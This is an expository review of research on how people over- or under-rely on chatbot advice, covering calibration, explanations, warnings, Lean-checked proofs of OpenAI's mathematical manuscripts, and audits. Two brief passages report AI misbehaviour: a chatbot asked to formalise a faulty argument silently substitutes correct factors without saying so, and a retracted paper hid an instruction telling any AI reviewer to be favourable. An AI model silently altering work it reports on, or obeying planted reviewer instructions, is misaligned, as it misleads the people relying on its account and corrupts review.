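When no money was at stake, people with AI got 9.2 per cent of the questions right across three experiments, compared with 27.5 per cent for people without it. People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have led some of them away from answers they knew or would have guessed. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

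Some participants could earn 10 cents for each right answer and lose 10 for each wrong one, while "I don't know" earned nothing, so it paid to answer only if they were more than 50 per cent sure. In the first experiment with payments, people who could consult the AI were right 17 per cent of the time, declined 2 per cent of the time and were wrong 81 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 6.4 cents a question. People without AI were right 33 per cent of the time and declined 21 per cent of the time, so they lost about 1.3 cents a question. Both groups would have done better to decline every time. People are too ready to guess even without a chatbot, and access to this one increased their losses.

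Payments did make people somewhat more careful. They asked the AI for advice less often and got more answers right. In the two later experiments, where every question came with a reminder of the payments, people who could see AI advice more often declined to answer, but still did so at most 8 per cent of the time.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. The delegation was harmful, but people have to decide what to delegate before they know whether a tool is reliable, and nobody had told these participants that this one was not. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading chatbots, all three failed on the hardest but were often right about the others, so someone used to those chatbots could reasonably have expected a correct answer. If the AI had usually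 been right, the fall in "I don't know" answers would have been an improvement, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not test that case.

### People who follow AI too little

Economists have found people making the opposite mistake. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each statement came with a probability that it was true, which the researchers derived from the language model GPT-4o. The probabilities were *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 80 per cent of the statements marked 80 per cent were true. Participants could search the web, saw the right answer after each statement, and earned more for accurate judgments.

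Participants judged 30 statements each and were right 73.5 per cent of the time. If they had done no research and followed the AI's probability, answering "true" whenever it was above 50 per cent, they would have been right 73.3 per cent of the time. The figures are close because participants' gains over the AI on some statements offset their losses on others. When the AI's probability was 50 per cent, which gave no guidance, they were right 62 per cent of the time. But when it was below about 33 per cent or above about 69 per cent, they would have done better to follow it than to use their own judgement. In the second stage of the experiment, accuracy rose from 72.3 to 74.9 per cent when the researchers used the AI's answers for statements it was confident about and left the rest to people.

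People might override good advice because they underrate the adviser or overrate their own judgment. Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 4 to 1. The user's own search suggests that it is false, and searches like hers are right 70 per cent of the time, or odds of 7 to 3. If the AI's estimate and her search result are independent, the odds that the statement is true are 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 to 1, so she should answer "true". But if she thinks her searches are right 90 per cent of the time, she will put the odds at 4 to 9 and answer "false", even though she trusts the AI as much as she should.

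Agarwal and colleagues found that this second kind of mistake explained almost all of the shortfall. Their participants gave about the right weight to the AI but too much to what they had found out themselves, and 29 per cent of the statements they called definitely false were true. The explanation may not hold everywhere, since an earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues attributed the shortfall to too little confidence in the AI.

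Participants also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50 per cent chance. This saved effort where there was least to gain, and did little damage to the quality of their research. So they used the AI's confidence to decide how hard to work, but then gave their own findings too much weight when they made up their minds.

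The researchers ran the experiment in 2024. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, they estimate that the best possible division of work between people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. As the adviser improves, people can contribute less to accuracy, and overriding it is more likely to make the answer worse.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers chose the advice. A user who follows a random 80 per cent of an adviser's answers looks gullible if every answer is wrong, but stubborn if every answer is right, because she rejects 20 per cent of good advice. Marcoccia and colleagues used advice that was nearly always wrong, so they could observe overreliance but hardly any underreliance. Agarwal and colleagues used advice from an AI whose stated confidence roughly matched its accuracy. On statements where the AI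 was confident, its advice was usually right, so users could go wrong mostly by rejecting it.

People also seem to treat advice differently depending on how much they think they know. Someone who has no idea what colour a cartoon turtle was has nothing to set against a chatbot's answer, while someone who has searched the web for a minute has her own finding and may overrate it. Within Jones and colleagues' experiments, too, people were easier to persuade the less confident they had been beforehand. If people defer when they feel ignorant and resist when they feel sure, their reliance will match the adviser's reliability only as well as their confidence matches their knowledge. This explanation fits most of the results, though nobody designed these studies to test it against the alternatives.

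People also seem to defer more when they can converse with the adviser. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants saw only a line naming one answer as correct, with no reasons and no chance to reply. Across the helpful and unhelpful advisers, 17 per cent of them gave up a right answer that they had been confident in, compared with 42 per cent of those who had a conversation. The bare probability shown beside a statement in the fact-checking experiment is closer to the single line than to a conversation. But people can defer without a conversation, since they accepted most of the brief answers to the film questions.

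Feedback only partly explains how well people match their trust to a source's reliability. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people needed feedback to tell good advisers from bad ones, and in the puzzle experiments, participants accepted fewer errors when they got feedback. But participants in the fact-checking experiment saw the correct answer every time and still underused the AI. People may lose trust in an adviser after only a few bad results, but lose trust in themselves only after many more.

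The patient who asks the chatbot about her leg could trust it too much or too little. If she has no idea what is wrong, she will probably believe a confident answer whether or not she should. If she is already sure she has a clot because her aunt once had one, she may dismiss good advice.

### How often users question real answers

In the experiments, participants answered questions that somebody else had chosen. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how people respond to answers to their own questions, using conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to give to researchers. They found 368,644 user replies to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7 per cent of these, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without visibly questioning it.

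How often users questioned answers varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned more than 70 per cent of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing. That may be because a user who tries a suggested fix can often see straight away that it hasn't worked, and this kind of feedback made a difference in the experiments.

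The true rate of checking could be higher or lower than 28.7 per cent. A user who looks something up in another window and is satisfied counts as having accepted the answer, but a user who types "Are you sure?" counts as having checked it, even though the same chatbot responds. A language model sorted the users' replies into categories, and the researchers verified only samples of those it had labelled as checking or challenging, so they do not know how many such replies it missed. People who publish their conversations may also differ from people who don't.

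Biswas and Lin did not record which answers were correct, so even an exact rate of questioning would not show how well users match their trust to the chatbot's reliability. If 10 per cent of the answers were wrong, users who questioned 28.7 per cent might have questioned every wrong one or none of them.

Users often had little information for checking an answer against its source. About 32 per cent of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, though this count includes some false matches. Only 1.3 per cent contained a web address, although the saved records may be missing some links that users saw.

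## What makes people rely on AI advice more accurately

Researchers have tested several ways to help people judge a chatbot's answers: adding links, showing how confident the system is, explaining its reasons, warning people about mistakes, and making them stop and think. Most of these change how often people follow advice, but fewer help people follow the right advice and reject the wrong advice. The usual measures can obscure this difference, because overreliance falls whenever people become more suspicious of all advice.

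### Two ways to lose right answers

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures reliance only in cases where a person's own answer differs from the AI's, because when the two agree, nobody can tell which one she followed. Her *reliance level* is the share of these cases in which she goes with the AI. The paper compares her with an ideal user who has the same information, knows how likely each answer is to be right and always picks the likelier one.

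*Reliance loss* is what she loses by following the AI too often or too seldom. *Discrimination loss* is what she loses by following it on the wrong questions. Let R be the ideal user's score, B her own score, and M the best score anyone could get while following the AI exactly as often as she does. Then

reliance loss = R − M and discrimination loss = M − B.

Guo and colleagues divide both by the ideal user's advantage over someone who always follows the AI or always ignores it, whichever is better. This lets them compare experiments with different tasks.

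Suppose a patient and a chatbot disagree on 40 yes-or-no questions about her health. On 20 of them the chatbot has all the facts, and it is right on 18. On the other 20 she forgot to mention something important, such as a long flight, and the chatbot is right on only 4. If she can tell the two kinds apart by rereading what she typed, she should follow it on the first 20 and keep her own answer on the rest, which would give her 18 + 16 = 34 right answers. The table compares this with the number she can expect if she cannot tell them apart.

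| How she decides | Times she follows | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 40 | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| Follows on a random 30 | 30 | 21 | 6 | 7 |
| Follows on a random 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| Follows on the best 20 | 20 | 34 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who follows the chatbot on a random 30 questions is relying on it too much. If a warning persuades her to follow it on a random 20 instead, her reliance level will be perfect, but she will get one fewer question right, because she will have rejected right and wrong answers alike and the chatbot was right slightly more often than she was. To do better, she has to know which 20 to follow.

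Discrimination loss is a flawed measure because it depends on how often someone follows the AI as well as on how well she can judge it. The first row shows this: a user who always follows the AI has no discrimination loss, but only because she never has to choose.

Guo and colleagues used their measure to reanalyse earlier experiments, including one in which Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Whatever kind of explanation participants saw, they would have done better to follow the AI every time, and even an ideal user could have improved on it only a little. Participants had a smaller discrimination loss when they were told how accurate the AI was than when they saw a heat map of the review. This is a little surprising, since a single accuracy figure doesn't show which reviews the AI got wrong, but the figure may have helped people compare the AI's judgement with their own.

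The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used questions from a law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Explanations had not improved results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people follow the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it more than the ideal user would, but that most of their losses came from following it on the wrong questions.

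This conclusion may overstate how well people could have done. When every question is different, the simplest estimate of the ideal score uses hindsight, so it includes some losses that nobody could have avoided. Guo and colleagues relied mainly on that estimate, though they report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

### Stated confidence

A confidence rating can help people tell right advice from wrong because it varies from one answer to the next. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right half the time.

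On eight puzzles, the AI's advice was labelled high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong, and participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw it. On seven others the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. People tended to accept wrong advice labelled high confidence and reject right advice labelled low confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of label calibrated, but it is more accurate than calibration requires, since even a calibrated adviser is wrong on one in five of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence. The gain of 20 points is closer to what people might get from an adviser whose labels always identified its mistakes. Participants also saw both kinds of label mixed together. The high and low labels were correct on eight puzzles and misleading on seven, so people were still using labels that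 were almost worthless as a guide.

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested calibration in the ordinary sense. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, with three choices for each. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the group.

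| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy | Noticed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

The two experiments probably show different problems. If an AI adds ten points to its confidence in every answer, its most confident answers are still its best ones, so a user can tell which advice is stronger, but she will follow too much of it. For example, if she is 75 per cent sure of her own answer and the AI's stated confidence is 80 per cent when it should be 70, she will switch when she should not. This is mainly a reliance loss, whereas labels that are high for wrong answers and low for right ones leave her unable to discriminate between good and bad advice.

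In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on their answers. About three quarters now recognised the mismatch between the AI's confidence and its accuracy. But participants also lost trust in the AI's predictions, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more good advice. They did not do significantly better than people who had received no such help. Feedback had helped people tell good advisers from bad ones in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but here people had to correct one adviser's figures, for example by subtracting ten points if the AI added ten, which is harder.

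It would be safer to correct an AI's stated confidence before users see it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle AI errors, reports that Steyvers and colleagues did this with language models. When the wording of an explanation matched the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But Raees and Papangelis list showing an AI's uncertainty among the remedies that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

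### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Explanations seem to give users more to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One participant said that the more ChatGPT explained, the more they could rely on it. Others looked for sources or noticed when it contradicted itself.

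The researchers then tested these features on 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without supporting details, and with and without links to sources.

Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to follow right answers, though less so than explanations did, and less likely to follow wrong ones. Both explanations and sources made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

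People also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was none. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, as if a chatbot told the patient that a clot was unlikely because both her legs were swollen and then advised her to rest the swollen one. But the contradictions had arisen naturally and were not randomly assigned, so those three answers may have been less convincing for other reasons. Kim and colleagues suggest that a system could highlight its contradictions, though this would not help with a wrong answer whose explanation was consistent.

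Links are most useful if people open them. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six questions and a GPT-4.1 chatbot that always supplied links. Its first answer was wrong half the time. Participants also had a button for searching the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Excluding AI tools and summaries, only 1 per cent of those pages came from the chatbot's links.

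Most people either checked every answer or checked none. Of the participants, 82 visited at least one ordinary web page for each of the six questions, and 63 never visited one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong made no detectable difference to how much people checked, so they were not focusing on the answers that needed it. They searched more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but they judged this poorly and so often rejected right answers.

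Visiting other AI tools predicted more right answers, but mainly when the first chatbot was already right. When it was wrong, consulting another AI made no clear difference, as one might expect if AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. Visiting more web pages did not predict more right answers.

Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's tone. For half the participants, it began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional language. This warm version roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. The researchers present this as an effect specific to wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was nearly the same and only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Warmth may make people agree more whether the answer is right or wrong, in which case a neutral tone would reduce reliance without improving judgement.

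### Making people think first

Designers can make it harder for people to accept advice without thinking. *Cognitive forcing* adds a step that interrupts quick acceptance, such as a delay or a request for the user's own answer before she sees the AI's. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the remedies with a positive effect. Across all remedies, only 7 of the 22 papers they reviewed reported a positive effect on appropriate reliance, while 5 reported a negative effect and 6 no clear effect.

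Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) that compared three remedies. In it, 400 people used a language model's advice to answer logic questions from the law school admission test and to estimate numbers from images. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw highlighting on the words the model was least sure of, and others saw advice that implied an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out. With the third remedy, a chatbot would explain to the patient how an infection differs from a clot and leave her to decide which description fits her leg.

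Each remedy reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but none generally improved appropriate reliance. People followed less of the wrong advice, but also less of the right advice. In some conditions, they also became more confident after making bad decisions. Working out an answer takes effort, which is wasted if the user doesn't know enough to notice a mistake.

Effort probably helps most when people could have found the error but did not try. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to follow bad advice when a right answer matters more to them, as in an email to their boss. Making everyone pause on every question may waste effort on answers that are almost certainly right. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, putting less effort into such answers did little harm.

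### Adapting to the user's trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested intervening only when a user trusted the AI very much or very little. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

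Doctors' trust in the AI affected whether they went on to accept its diagnoses. When their trust was high, they accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

The researchers used explanations to counter both low and high trust. When trust fell below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer, which reduced underreliance by 13 to 31 per cent and raised accuracy by 10 to 19 per cent, depending on the task. When trust rose above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which reduced overreliance by 10 to 23 per cent and raised accuracy by 8 to 20 per cent.

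Giving reasons every time worked less well, and supporting reasons on every problem made doctors less accurate. This fits what Kim and colleagues found: explanations raise reliance on all advice, which is useful only when people rely too little. Forcing a ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced overreliance. A message claiming that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low.

To see whether people got better at telling right advice from wrong or only changed how often they followed it, we can add the share of wrong advice they follow to the share of right advice they reject. Someone who follows a random 70 per cent of advice will follow 70 per cent of the wrong answers and reject 30 per cent of the right ones. The sum is always 100 for people who cannot tell the difference, however often they follow advice. In a test with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, the sum at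 moments of very high or low trust was 83.5 without the intervention and 68.2 with it, and accuracy was 58 per cent without it and 68 per cent with it. So people with the intervention were better at choosing which answers to follow, though each group had only 30 participants.

This is the most promising result among the remedies, but it would be difficult to apply. Participants reported their trust after every problem, which few users would tolerate. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead, their methods were poor at detecting moments of high or low trust. Participants also saw the right answer each time, whereas a patient with a swollen leg may never learn it. High trust is not always excessive, and the researchers acknowledge that giving users reasons to doubt an AI could do harm if it is much more accurate than they are. A company that knew how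 much each user trusted its chatbot could also use that knowledge to persuade them.

### Warnings and organisations

Warning people that the AI can make mistakes is the simplest remedy, but Blanchard and colleagues found that it had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they reviewed. In a randomised trial, medical students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice no differently from students who did not. In another experiment, people who learned about AI's weaknesses as a source trusted it less in general, but specific false claims from AI influenced them just as much.

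Even people who take a general warning seriously cannot use it to decide which answers to doubt, because it applies equally to all of them. More specific warnings seem to work better. Cabrera and colleagues described to users where an AI tended to fail, which helped them detect errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. A warning that a chatbot often misses blood clots when people do not mention recent travel would give the patient a reason to mention her flight.

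Blanchard and colleagues focus mainly on advisers that an organisation endorses, such as a hospital's or airline's chatbot. People may reasonably assume that a hospital has checked what its chatbot tells them, and the hospital's advertising may encourage that assumption. If the hospital adds a disclaimer, it is asking people to doubt advice that it encourages them to trust on the rest of its website. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

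We have very little direct evidence on whether people check such advisers less. Most studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed used unbranded systems, and nearly all measured whether people followed the advice, not whether they doubted it or tried to check it. When a warning fails, it is therefore hard to tell whether people ignored it or looked for the mistake and didn't find it. People who ignored the warning might need a better one, but those who looked and found nothing would need an easier way to check. None of the studies compared how closely people examine different kinds of content, so we do not know whether a patient would question a hospital chatbot more closely about a drug dose than about visiting hours.

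### Tests with real chatbots

Much of this evidence comes from advisers quite unlike the chatbots people now use. Fregosi and colleagues used scripted advice, and the AI that Li and colleagues studied only named cities and gave percentages. Kim and colleagues used text from real systems, but participants could not reply to it. Srinivasan and Thomason used a real but small model, and its users also received fixed advice instead of holding a conversation. Of these five groups, only Yazan and colleagues let people talk freely with a working chatbot and search the web, and their chatbot, GPT-4.1, is no longer a leading model.

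Better models may also make the remaining mistakes harder for users to catch. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that earlier chatbots had got wrong, but newer chatbots could answer most of them, so the researchers had to write harder questions, on which online sources conflicted or a small detail changed the answer. Search results for these questions could mislead a person as easily as they could a chatbot, which may be why people who visited more web pages did no better.

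## Who does the checking when the user cannot

Most remedies researchers have tried leave the checking to the user, but a confidence rating will not teach a patient to read an ultrasound scan. In science, other people do the checking. Kuhn's examples suggested that scientific authority deserves trust when competent people can check the work, some of them have a reason to, and failures become known. An AI adviser could in principle meet the same conditions. Mathematics is the best place to see whether any AI adviser does, because a proof is supposed to contain everything a competent reader needs to check it.

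### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. They include claimed solutions to problems that some mathematicians have spent their careers on.

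A day later OpenAI withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Reports disagree about who found the wrong sign. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says the company found the problems in an internal audit.

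Either way, the failure came to light quickly, and OpenAI keeps earlier versions of corrected manuscripts public. Mathematicians also have plenty of reason to check a machine's claimed solutions to their favourite problems, but they lack the time. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he thought seven of them relevant, and that only one had a formal proof that a computer had checked. Another mathematician found just reading the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming.

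### What a Lean proof establishes

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs for a computer to check. Each step must follow by a fixed rule from the axioms or from earlier steps. A small program called the kernel checks every step, including those a tired referee might skip because they look obvious. If the kernel accepts a complete proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether the proof's author was a professor or a model with no understanding.

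With a Lean proof, some people can check a claim they could not have checked before. An author can still cheat by adding a convenient axiom, or by using Lean's keyword "sorry", which leaves a step unproved, but anyone with some training in Lean can look for both and run the check again. In *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the software company noze did not feel qualified to judge the mathematics in ten results that OpenAI had published in August, but thought it could still comment on how OpenAI had guaranteed them.

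Somebody still has to decide whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula that looks right on paper may mean something else. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the results. They then had AI models search for errors and checked what the models found. Eleven of the 50 translations were wrong. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. A larger collection of 3,604 formal statements has had 511 such corrections, about one for every seven statements.

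These rates come from statements without proofs, so they may not apply to OpenAI's results, because trying to prove a badly worded statement often reveals that something is wrong with it. Even when the proof is enormous, the statement may be short enough for a specialist to read in an afternoon, though she also has to read the definitions it uses.

A Lean proof also does not show that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with a school-level example. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave a chatbot a faulty argument based on the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to put the argument into Lean. The chatbot used the right factors instead, without saying so. Lean accepted the proof, but the written argument was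 still wrong.

Bastounis and his colleagues found a similar mismatch in a much bigger result. In September, OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. At one point the written proof controls the size of a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean proof needs five. The Lean proof therefore establishes a weaker estimate, and does so by a different method. Bastounis and his colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

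Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can accept the Lean proof, once experts agree on what the formal statement means. Mathematicians who want to learn the method also need the written proof to be right, and they have to check it in the usual way.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, corrected him straight away. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing ones in the literature, so the announcement would have been wrong even if all the proofs were valid.

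### The results without a Lean proof

Infobae and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* both report that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results have no Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

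If 95 per cent of the 216 results are right, about 11 are wrong. A layperson who believes one of the results because OpenAI published it will probably be fine, but a mathematician who builds on them takes a bigger risk. If her proof uses five of them and their errors are independent, all five will be right only about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). Two other manuscripts failed in this way because of the wrong sign in October.

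The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more optimistic in *New Math from OpenAI*. He argues that many mathematicians would love to find a mistake, so they would have found many more by now if the model's own checking were poor. This is some evidence that the checking is good, but its strength depends on how many of the manuscripts people have read closely. If competent readers have worked through only one in ten, three known failures might mean about thirty in all. That estimate could easily be too high, because the three failures had a single cause and readers may have started with the manuscripts that looked least plausible. Mowshowitz also points out that the withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs, so the errors found so far are where one would expect them.

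Later checks have found many mistakes but fewer false conclusions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, not all of which may belong to the October release. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision. A mistake in a proof is therefore a reason to withhold belief until someone repairs it, but only weak evidence that the theorem is false.

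General chatbots, which a layperson might ask to do the checking, have erred in both directions. The same notes describe a proof that passed three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, before OSVerify found an error that invalidated it. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that when Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked ChatGPT about one of the most prominent October results, it dismissed the result as a serious hallucination. That verdict is not much evidence that the result is wrong, and a user who cannot follow the proof cannot tell whether the dismissal is justified.

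### Access to the work and to the failures

Even competent checkers cannot help if they cannot see the work. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, "exists" in the sense that it rests on rigorous foundations. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI has given it to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. The physicist and blogger Peter Woit complains in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that the announcement makes it hard to know exactly what OpenAI claims to have proved. The company says it has a computer-checkable version in Lean, but unless outsiders can run it, they have to take the company's word that the proof is correct.

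OpenAI was more open about a second result, on how quickly a computer can solve certain logic problems. It published the proof and invited specialists to examine it, including two of the people who proposed the hypothesis it would refute if correct. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the specialists are unpaid, signed no confidentiality agreement and insist that taking part does not certify the result. But the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI consults, had just advised companies against choosing in advance who sees their results first. It warned of unequal access, biased selection and borrowed reputation. Borrowed reputation is a particular danger for laypeople, who may hear that famous experts are examining a proof and conclude that they have approved it.

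Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. A list of successes shows what the model can do, but a user also needs to know how often its proofs are wrong. Suppose the model produces proofs for 500 problems and 350 of them are correct. If the company publishes only the proofs it has verified, readers will see a nearly perfect record, while someone using the same model at home will get a wrong proof three times in ten.

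### Tests and audits of everyday advice

The chatbot's answer about the patient's leg meets these conditions much less well. Any doctor could check the answer, but none sees it, and her own doctor has no particular reason to review it. If it is wrong, other people will probably never find out, and she may not recognise the error herself. Software could not certify the answer as Lean certifies a theorem, because whether she has a clot depends on facts about her leg that she may not have typed in.

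Independent evaluators can do some of the checking with benchmarks, which measure how reliable a chatbot is on the kinds of case they include. But rare failures are easy to miss. Suppose a chatbot wrongly reassures one in every hundred people who have a clot. An evaluator who tests it on 100 clot cases has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures (0.99¹⁰⁰). She needs about 300 cases to reduce that chance to 5 per cent, and she has to repeat the test when the company changes the model.

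Much of the best-known independent testing checks whether models could help people do serious harm, not whether their advice is reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute, for example, tests whether models can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. These tests matter to everyone, but a model could pass all of them and still be very bad at recognising a blood clot. Knowing more biology may even make a model both more dangerous and better at diagnosis. A patient who hears that independent experts have tested her chatbot for safety should ask whether they tested its medical advice.

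Auditors often check whether a company has the controls it claims to have and follows its own rules, and they may not examine the answers at all, much as a hygiene inspector checks a restaurant's fridge without tasting the food. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord's main weakness is that it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, as suggested by the title of the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

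Illinois has gone further by legislating for annual audits, but these don't begin until 2028. California's registry identifies auditors, which could help a hospital choose one, but being listed is no more evidence of an auditor's good judgement than a licence is of a doctor's. New York City is considering a bill closer to what the patient needs. Voss (2026), in *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error*, reports that the bill would ban deploying an AI model without outside certification, which would cover how well the model performs its task as well as safety, privacy and discrimination. The bill would have to define the task of a general chatbot, which people ask about almost everything.

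It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor, because an auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to go easy on it. The mathematicians' warning about borrowed reputation applies here too. An audit is much more useful to users if the auditor publishes the cases it tried and the failures it found.

Systematic checks can find errors that competent individuals miss. Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to works that do not exist. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* reports that they found such a reference in one paper in 2,828 from 2023, and in one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. The rise coincided with the spread of AI writing tools. Referees and editors could have looked up any of these references in a minute or two, but apparently did not have enough reason to. Some referees may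 be leaving the work to AI as well. One publisher retracted a paper after a reader found a tiny hidden instruction in it telling any AI reviewer to be favourable.

### Whether the checkers keep their skill

All of this checking relies on people who know enough to do it, and they keep their skill by practising. If AI systems do most of the work, these people will practise less and may miss errors they would once have caught, just when others depend on them most. The problem could be worse for students. Kuhn thought they learned to do science by working through standard problems, so a student who gets the answers from a chatbot may never acquire the skill. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who thinks there is a chance that human expertise in mathematics will be "totally lost".

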